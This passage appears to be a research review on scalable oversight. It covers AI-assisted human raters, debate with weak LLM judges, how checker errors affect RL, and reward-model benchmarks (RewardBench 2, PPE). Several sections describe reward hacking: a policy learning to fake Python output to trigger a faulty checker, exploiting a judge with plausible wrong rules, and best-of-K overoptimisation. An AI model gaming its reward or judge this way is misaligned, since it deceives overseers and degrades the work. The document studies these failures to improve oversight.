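The best form of assistance therefore depends on how often the model is right. If the effects in the table held at every level of accuracy, showing the verdict would beat showing evidence alone once the model was right more than about 74% of the time. A developer who tested the two designs on all 1,918 sentences could easily choose the one that does worse on the hard cases. On the sentences where the model was most confident, it beat every group of raters, so there was little reason to ask them.

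### Practice, pay and cost

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with evidence so they could take majority votes. On the uncertain sentences, these votes were right 84.5% of the time, which raised the hybrid's score from 89.3% to 91.3%. This is the study's best result, but it compares assisted ratings with unassisted ones from an earlier round, and many raters had practised in between.

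A final round ran the assisted and unassisted conditions at the same time. By then, individual raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The hybrid scored 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, a negligible difference, so practice may explain much of the earlier two-point gain. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An assistant that helps new raters can apparently make experienced ones less accurate, so a developer would have to keep retesting it.

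Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but this bonus did not significantly change accuracy on the uncertain sentences. Accuracy went from 67.3% to 68.9% for unassisted raters and from 73.3% to 72.4% for raters with evidence. The bonus did seem to make unassisted raters more careful on the sentences that the model got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the model's verdict over-relied on it just as much with the bonus as without it.

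Every form of assistance also made raters slower, and evidence slowed them more than most. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same money on extra unassisted raters would have helped more. Extra raters are a serious alternative, because majority voting added about 9 points to the accuracy of evidence-assisted raters on the uncertain sentences, more than the evidence did.

The hybrid has not carried over well to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain led, tested hybrids on questions from nine datasets, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly and the best hybrid 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from zero. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and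 the model's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were, performing no better than chance on the deception tasks.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and a non-significant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, although people did no worse than they had alone. The problem was milder than in the fact-checking study, where seeing the model's verdict made people less accurate.

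### Weak judges and strong critics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, uses a weaker model as the judge instead of human raters. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer, and the judge labels it correct or incorrect without seeing the answer key. The study compares two main arrangements. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer to the judge over two rounds. In debate, the same strong model also plays a critic, which examines the answer and argues for or against it.

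Both sides can say what they believe, whereas many earlier experiments made the consultant defend an assigned side. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), for example, debate outperformed consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer to defend. Consultancy is a weak baseline in this setup because the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time.

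A program can check the answers to both sets of tasks. The first set is 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a solution is correct. The second is the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, where the solver must work out a rule from examples and reproduce a grid exactly.

The main measure is macro-F1. For each class, correct answers and incorrect answers, F1 is

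2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. It penalises a judge that approves everything. If 75% of answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 75%, but it scores 0.86 on the correct class and 0 on the incorrect one, for a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points (95% interval) | False approvals, consultancy → debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
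|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

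Debate helped three pairings and had no measurable effect on the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points, so the paper gives the range as 7 to 16.

Most of the benefit came from fewer false approvals, where the judge accepts a wrong answer. These fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings, while false rejections of correct answers hardly changed. These figures are shares of all tasks, so they understate the effect on wrong answers. Only about a quarter of Qwen3.5-122B's answers were wrong, and its judge approved roughly 61% of those under consultancy and 33% under debate.

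Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique. When the researchers gave the judge only the answer and the critic's first assessment, it reached the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of tasks in the successful pairings. This version was also much cheaper, at about $0.76 per puzzle for the Opus pairing, compared with $1.55 for the full debate. On code, giving the first pairing's judge a second consultant with its own answer, rather than a critic, produced no significant gain.

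### When a critique helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critique helped only when the critic classified answers better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where critiques didn't help, the critic's macro-F1 was about the same as the judge's when the judge saw only the answer, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critique. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough to make critiques help.

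Two transcripts show how checking can change a judge's verdict. One contest problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's code rejected only totals below n. Without the critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the sample inputs and approved the code. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge wrote its own three-node test, saw the code fail and rejected the answer.

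The gpt-oss-20B judge handled a similar warning badly. The critic correctly said that the code would fail when the input was 0, although the critic misstated the code's output. The judge wrote out a table of checks that wrongly described the code as having a special case for 0, and it approved the code with 99% confidence.

The evidence that checking matters is weaker than the accuracy figures. Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking, but no person has verified its labels. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so it is unclear whether either would be enough alone. With only five pairings, other explanations remain possible. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics, describes the pattern as a threshold in the judge's capability. Their May paper had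 found that the judge's raw ability to solve the tasks did not predict where debate would help.

A stronger judge can also make the critic largely unnecessary. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge was much better at assessing answers without a critic while debate scores hardly changed. When they also used the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critique was within about 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer who only wanted accurate labels could do nearly as well by using the critic's verdicts directly. The judge might still be useful if the critic is biased or dishonest, but these experiments did not test that.

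In contrast, earlier work by two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, partly because judges endorsed plausible arguments when both sides were wrong. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of wrong answers under debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes this mainly to faulty tests. An AI-assisted audit flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, which is ten days, but its test required nine. The judge had approved correct code that the answer key marked wrong.

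### False approvals and false rejections

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal argue that false approvals matter more than false rejections when labels serve as rewards, because a false approval rewards the policy for flawed work, while a false rejection only withholds a deserved reward. They did not train a policy on their labels, so the evidence for this claim has to come from other work, mostly on training with automatic checkers.

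If a checker's errors are purely random, false approvals and false rejections should weaken the training signal equally. A checker that approves wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b rewards correct answers with probability 1 − b and wrong ones with probability a. The policy learns from the gap between the two, 1 − a − b, which both kinds of error shrink equally. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that false approvals still do slightly more harm in practice. In one coding experiment with a gap of 0.3, the trained model scored 14.6 when most errors were false approvals and 16.0 when most were false rejections. With no errors, it scored 20.8.

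The asymmetry becomes much larger when errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic using checkers with planted errors. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, but later than usual. Another checker approved any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and invent the code's output, and its arithmetic collapsed. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, against 85.6% with a perfect checker.

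Training pushes a policy away from false rejections and towards false approvals. If a rater rejects correct work, the lost reward pushes the policy to present that work differently, and the error then disappears. Wrong work that the rater approves keeps earning reward, so the error persists.

The damage depends on what the policy has to do to get the false approval. When Egashira and colleagues used "Certainly" as the trigger, the model mostly added the word to an otherwise sensible solution, and its accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but produced worse models.

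The evidence of serious harm is mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on leaky coding tests, which let some wrong programs pass, with training on repaired ones. The average effect on held-out problems was limited, and the policy did not collect more false rewards during training. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a stronger policy might still have found the leaks. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise cautions that its coding experiments do not establish that false approvals are intrinsically more harmful.

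False rejections also harm training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy trained on such labels would get little credit for solving the problems it most needed to learn. If a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the policy can learn nothing there.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes trusting a checker's rejections while treating its approvals as unconfirmed. That suits checkers whose rejections are nearly always right. Under debate, however, about 16% of the Qwen3.5-35B judge's rejections were wrong, compared with 11% of its approvals. Most of the answers it judged were correct, so even a low rate of false rejection meant that a large share of its few rejections were wrong.

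The false approvals that survived debate look like errors a policy could learn to exploit. On the ARC puzzles, nearly all occurred because the judge accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against that rule instead of against the examples. Even with a critic present, Opus 4.5 approved nearly half of the wrong answers. A policy trained against this judge could earn rewards by stating a plausible rule and applying it consistently, even if the rule was wrong.

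## RewardBench 2: what a reward-model benchmark predicts

Better labels affect the policy only through what a reward model learns from them, so the reward model is the next place to look for an improvement. Scoring a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, far less than training a policy with it. To test whether the benchmark can replace policy training, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select responses and 17 to train policies.

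### Fixed pairs in the first RewardBench

Until 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out items from existing preference datasets. Raters disagree so often in these datasets that accuracy levels off at 60% to 70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses pairs in which one response is worse for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two separately and gets the item right if the chosen response scores higher, so guessing yields 50%.

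The prompts cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Most of the reasoning items pair a working function with a buggy version, in one of six programming languages. The final score also includes four older preference test sets, at half weight.

Many of the prompts and responses came from existing evaluations such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which developers also use to test finished policies. In one set of 100 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model could do well by recognising polish. In the mathematics items, humans wrote the correct solutions and language models wrote the wrong ones, which gives a reward model another clue unrelated to correctness. The leading reward model in Lambert and colleagues' comparison already scored 96.9% on ordinary chat, but only 76.8% on hard chat.

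Some reward-model training data overlapped with RewardBench prompts, which contaminated the benchmark. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 overlapping preference pairs from their training data. Another reward model in that study scores 95.0 on RewardBench, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

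### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 came out in 2025, and Malik and colleagues published it at ICLR in 2026. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions to chatbots, which the WildChat project collected with users' consent. The researchers compared the prompts with twenty common evaluations to make sure none overlapped. Outside the Ties domain, each item has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would get 25% right.

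| Domain | Items | What the reward model must recognise | How the researchers checked the labels | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a constraint | A program, then a person | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | Majority vote, then a person | 77.6 |
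| Safety | 450 | The response that handles a risky request properly | Written criteria, then a person | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked | Checked the method, not every item | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer, without strong favourites | By hand | 81.2 |

One item that tests precise instruction following starts with a question about the root meaning of the word "politics". The researchers add a constraint that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. They sample responses from a strong model and use the program to select one that obeys the constraint and three that don't. All four come from the same model so that they are about equally good in other respects. Otherwise, a good answer without emojis might deserve to beat a poor one with them. Someone then reads the item to confirm that obeying the constraint hasn't spoiled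 the answer.

The reward model scores each response to the question. Suppose the obedient response gets 2.1 and the other three get 2.4, 0.3 and −1.0. The reward model has put two of the three pairs in the right order, but it earns no credit for the item.

Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. The new format alone could explain much of the drop, because a model must now rank the right response above three wrong ones instead of one. If a reward model ranks the right response above any single wrong one 90% of the time, its accuracy on these four-way items will be 90% if its errors always fall on the same items and 70% if no two errors fall on the same item. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the new prompts are harder.

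Ties needs a separate rule because its questions have several correct answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model gets credit for scoring every correct color above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between its lowest-scored correct answer and its highest-scored wrong answer is larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Ties is the only domain in which the size of a score gap counts. Suppose the model gives red 3.0, green 2.5, violet 2.0 and brown 1.8. It passes the first test but fails the second, because red scores 1.0 above violet while violet scores only 0.2 above brown. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from violet to red, both correct, than by switching from brown to violet.

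Many of the wrong answers are artificial, which probably makes them easier to spot. For just over half of the factuality items, the researchers told a model to insert subtle errors. They found that reward models had more trouble with errors that models made naturally, which are the errors a policy makes in training. For the Focus items, a language model rewrote the question slightly, and the wrong responses answer the rewritten version.

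### Scores in 2026 and three other benchmarks

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the published RewardBench 2 results with an average of 84.1, and a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* still places it near the top. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model used as a judge, but leaves out the Ties subset. Without Ties, the Skywork model averages 84.7, which puts DeepSeek about 2 points ahead. That lead isn't secure, because DeepSeek was tested on only 60 items for precise instructions and 83 for mathematics.

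DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.3 on RewardBench 2 without help. Yue and colleagues raised this by 18.5 points without changing the model's weights. They had it study 100 labelled items from each domain and write evaluation instructions for itself, then tested it on the remaining items. Its safety score rose from 68.0 to 96.4. Some of this gain presumably comes from better judgement, but some must come from learning what the benchmark's makers count as a proper refusal. A reward model trained on new labels could gain points in the same way if the labelling instructions happened to match the benchmark's conventions.

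**RM-Bench** tests whether a reward model judges content rather than style. According to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), it focuses on subtle differences in content and has three levels of difficulty. In the hard setting, the wrong answer is presented with more polish. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the previous-generation Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 at 88.9% on easy items and 42.1% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The best model in the same list, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 97.6% and 93.5%, with an average of 96.0%.

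**RMB** has much wider coverage, with 25,845 items across 49 use cases. Its prompts come from real chatbot conversations, but an LLM judge picked the better responses, so a high score means agreement with that judge. **JudgeBench** comes from research on LLM judges and pairs correct with incorrect answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 80.0 on JudgeBench in the *Skill-RM* comparison, and RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B-A3B, which writes out its reasoning, scores 82.0.

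### Selecting among 16 samples

For the first validation, Malik and colleagues took prompts from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. They generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Each of the 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest, and the researchers calculated how well those picks did.

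The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87, so the score accounts for about three quarters of the variation in those results between reward models (0.87² = 0.76). Factuality was the most predictive domain. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven evaluations requires the skills they cover.

The 0.87 figure depends on the range of reward models tested and on the model that generated the responses. The 113 reward models range from very poor to very good, and any sensible test can separate those extremes. The ranking is less reliable among similar models. One reward model scored 60.0 on the benchmark and had a best-of-16 average of 53.6, while another scored 67.1 but averaged only 50.0. The researchers also tried stronger generators but rejected them because too many of the 16 responses were already correct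 for the choice to matter much. The 0.87 may therefore not hold for a developer selecting among responses from a strong model.

### Training with 17 reward models

The second validation used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from Tulu's preference data. That model averaged 54.1 over nine evaluations before PPO. For comparison, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, raises the average to 60.3.

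| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Different lineage (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
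| Same lineage, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8, 67.1 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |

(The last two columns average different sets of evaluations, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them scored within 1.2 points of one another. Across these nine, the correlation between benchmark score and policy result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.71, though the weakest of the nine accounts for much of it.

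Very low scores did predict poor training results. The reward model that scored 6.1, far below chance, made the policy much worse. The one that scored 22.1, close to chance, left the policy's performance almost unchanged, and the one that scored 41.4 improved it modestly. RewardBench 2 can therefore identify a reward model that will fail in training, but scores above about 50 did not predict which model would train the best policy.

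The plateau may partly reflect the method of measurement, because RewardBench 2 reports the best checkpoint from each training run, across various settings. Two reward models could lead to the same peak even if one policy then collapsed and the other stayed stable, as happened in Google DeepMind's debate experiment, where the critic's main benefit appeared late in training. All nine policies also finished close to the DPO result, so this policy and these prompts may not have allowed much more improvement.

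The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results of all 17, yet their policies hardly improved on the starting point. Lineage here means something narrower than a shared base model, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from the same Llama base. Three of the reward models can be compared fairly cleanly because they used the same preference data, learning rate and number of training passes. The one built on Llama Instruct scored 69.5 on the benchmark, and its policy scored 56.4. The two built on Tulu scored 60.0 and 58.9, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3.

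Malik and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the last row to a mismatch in prompts, because those reward models were trained on Skywork's preference data but scored responses to Tulu's prompts. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, since Skywork's data also differs in its responses and labels, and either could be the cause. Reward models trained on both datasets produced policies that scored about 60, so adding data that covered the policy's prompts was enough to remove the problem.

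These results come from one small policy and five mismatched reward models. The gap persisted when the researchers reran the mismatched models with a weaker KL penalty, and the same pattern appeared with scores from RM-Bench and the first RewardBench. Earlier work by another group, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

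### Why selection and training come apart

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. For the mismatched models, the problem must have arisen during training, because the Llama-based reward models could judge the starting policy's output well. They were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's responses, even though Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model.

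Best-of-N sampling keeps the policy close to where it started, because choosing one response out of 16 can make any response at most 16 times as likely. Training has no such limit, and at the KL penalty in these PPO runs (β = 0.05), a half-point score gap is enough to multiply the odds of one response over another by about 22,000. A response too rare to appear among 16 samples can therefore become the policy's usual answer, and neither the benchmark nor the best-of-16 test measures how the reward model scores it.

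*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this drift with a small experiment in which each "response" is a point on a plane with a known true reward. The reward model starts out accurate on the policy's own samples. As the policy moves, the reward model becomes less accurate, and the true reward rises for a while and then declines. Retraining the reward model around the policy's new position fixes the problem, and after three rounds the policy is close to the best possible. Language is far more complicated than a plane, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't establish how often it occurs.

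Best-of-16 sampling and training are probably sensitive to different errors in the reward model. In best-of-16, a random mistake can make the developer miss a good answer to that prompt. In training, random mistakes largely average out, while consistent ones build up. This would explain why a mediocre reward model can train a policy as well as a good one, and why a model with a consistent bias can score highly and still damage the policy.

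Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that some ranking errors do no harm in training and others even help. In the simplest version of their setting, the policy raises or lowers its tendency to give a response y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the current probability of the response and r(y) its reward. An error on a very unlikely response has little effect because π(y) is close to zero. Confusing two bad responses usually doesn't matter either, because both score below the average and the policy moves away from both.

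The helpful errors concern mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards the best response is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response over 17 times as fast, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay stuck there arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, which a benchmark would count as an error, the policy would go straight to the best one.

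The proof covers a single prompt and a much simplified policy, so they also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the policy's improvement was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts and against the same standard that graded the policies, so mismatched test prompts can't explain the weak correlation. They then tried a modified accuracy measure that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking when all the inferior responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better, but still poorly. The spread of a reward model's scores also affects training.

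### The 2024 comparison of data and reward models

A similar plateau had appeared a year before RewardBench 2. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from Tulu 2 13B and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn. It tested the resulting policies on 11 evaluations, where the starting policy averaged 56.8.

The data comparison used DPO to train one policy on each of 14 datasets, two of which were versions of the same dataset. Average scores ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Dataset size mattered little, and the policy trained on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs did as well as the one trained on HH-RLHF's 158,530.

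The reward-model comparison used PPO and kept the policy's training prompts fixed. The reward model was made larger, trained on a mixture of datasets, or both.

| Reward model | First RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | Policy average after PPO | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
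| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model on the benchmark had the lowest average score. All three "improved" reward models were better than the first at selecting among 16 samples, but only one trained a better policy, and most of that policy's gain was in mathematics.

Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference data matters most and the reward model's quality much less, even though in PPO the data acts through the reward model. But swapping datasets was a bigger change than swapping reward models. The 14 datasets differ in their prompts, responses, labels and size, whereas all four reward models learned from UltraFeedback, either alone or as part of the mixture. The results show that data can matter a great deal to a policy, and that RewardBench accuracy is a poor measure of how much.

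One pair of results comes closer to testing the labelling method alone. The two UltraFeedback versions each have 60,908 examples, but one bases its preferences on an overall score for each response, while the other averages separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The policy trained on the averaged scores reached 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the overall scores, a difference small enough to be noise.

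The choice of prompts also mattered, but only for some reward models. With prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a grade-school math test, the 70B reward models raised the policy's accuracy from 46% to as much as 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with prompts from any source other than UltraFeedback, which fits the idea that a reward model becomes less reliable on prompts unlike its training prompts.

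Reward-model size seems to matter more in some later work. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA compared reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters with a fixed recipe, and the largest produced the policy with the best results on ArenaHard, a chat evaluation. With the 7B reward model, the policy mainly learned to write longer answers. But a higher RewardBench score didn't reliably lead to a better ArenaHard score. The researchers found that it mattered more how easily a policy could exploit the reward model, for example by writing longer answers.

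### Copying the recipe and comparing labelling methods

Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to train a policy to take the recipe of the top-scoring reward model (its data and training method) and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the reward model itself. This should avoid the losses from mismatched lineages, but it won't necessarily produce a better policy, because among the nine well-matched reward models the higher-scoring recipes worked no better than the others. For best-of-N, where benchmark scores predict results, downloading the top model is reasonable.

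If one company trains a reward model on critic-assisted labels and another trains one on ordinary labels, a difference between their leaderboard scores is weak evidence about the labels, because the base models may also differ. Malik and colleagues' best reward models trained on the same combined preference data scored 68.2 when built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, 72.8 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 73.3 on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. That 5-point spread is as large as the effect of changing the data on a fixed base. The best reward models built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 63.5 with Tulu's data, 66.7 with Skywork's and 68.2 with both.

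Even with the base model held fixed, the dataset that scores higher on the benchmark can produce worse policies. Skywork's data beat Tulu's by about 3 points in that comparison. In PPO, however, policies averaged 60.1 with the six well-matched reward models trained on Tulu's data alone and 57.8 with the two trained on Skywork's alone. Tulu's data had an advantage because the policy's prompts came from the same source, but a developer choosing between two datasets also has a particular policy and set of prompts. Skywork's benchmark lead came mainly from Focus, where its data scored 93.7 to Tulu's 71.3. Tulu's data was well ahead on factuality, the domain that best predicted best-of-16 results.

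A fair test of assisted labels would therefore use prompts like those the policy will see and train both reward models from the same model lineage as the policy. A benchmark could then show whether the reward model had learned anything from the assistance, which might be enough for best-of-N sampling.

For training, the plateau makes a benefit hard to detect. The scores of the nine policies in the first row of the PPO table have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, even though their reward models differed widely. If repeated runs of one recipe vary about as much, detecting a half-point improvement from assisted labels would take about ten training runs for each group of raters.

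## Preference Proxy Evaluations: testing benchmark scores against public votes

The RewardBench 2 experiments graded policies with automatic tests, so they do not show whether people would have preferred the same policies. A year earlier, in September 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had trained nine policies, each with a different reward model, and let visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on their answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* describes this experiment and the accompanying benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It is the main public attempt to connect a reward model's test scores with people's choices between trained models.

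### Votes and checkable answers

One of PPE's two test sets comes from Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes. The set contains 16,038 pairs of answers with the visitors' votes. The answers come from 20 leading models of the time, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. Any errors in the answers are the models' own, whereas many answers in RewardBench contain errors planted on purpose.

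Pairwise accuracy is ranking accuracy on these votes, leaving out ties. The same votes can also be used to test whether a reward model ranks chatbots overall as people do. The researchers counted how often the reward model picked each of the 20 chatbots as the winner, then compared the resulting ranking with the voters' ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

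A reward model can predict individual votes poorly and still rank chatbots much as voters do. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest figure in the study, yet its ranking of the 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, the highest of any reward model. Errors on single answers cancel out over many comparisons if they don't favour a particular chatbot. Frick, Li and colleagues suggest in their post *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that accuracy on individual votes may suit training, where the reward model ranks individual responses, and that rank correlation may suit the evaluation of finished models.

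Pairwise accuracy has little room to rise. A rule that always prefers the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of the votes, and the best performer in 2024, a panel of LLM judges, reached 68.6%. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 62.7% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did better on RewardBench 2 in the same comparison, so its lower score here is probably due more to its tastes differing from the voters' than to worse judgement.

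The other test set is based on correctness instead of votes. Its 2,555 prompts come from five tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (Python programming) and IFEval (following instructions). One of four chatbots answered each prompt 32 times, and a program marked every response right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts with almost all right or almost all wrong responses. Because a single chatbot wrote all 32 responses to a prompt, a reward model can't gain points by recognising the better chatbot, which makes the task more like how reward models are used in training.

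### What a falling best-of-K curve shows

The 32 marked responses also show how a reward model holds up as it gets more to choose from. The best-of-K curve applies best-of-N selection to random samples of K responses and plots how often the pick is right,

E[g(s*)], where s* is the highest-scoring of the K responses and g is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong,

for every K from 1 to 32. At K = 1 there is nothing to choose, so the curve starts at the chatbot's own accuracy. A perfect reward model's curve never falls, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a right response.

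A curve that rises and then falls is a sign of overoptimisation: the reward model gives its highest scores to some wrong responses, and a larger sample is more likely to include one. Suppose 60% of responses are right and score 1, 35% are wrong and score 0, and 5% are wrong but score 2. The chance that the highest-scoring of K responses is right is 0.95^K − 0.35^K, which is 60% at K = 1, 81% at K = 3, 66% at K = 8 and 19% at K = 32. The same reward model would have a pairwise accuracy of 87.5%, because seven in eight wrong responses score below every right one.

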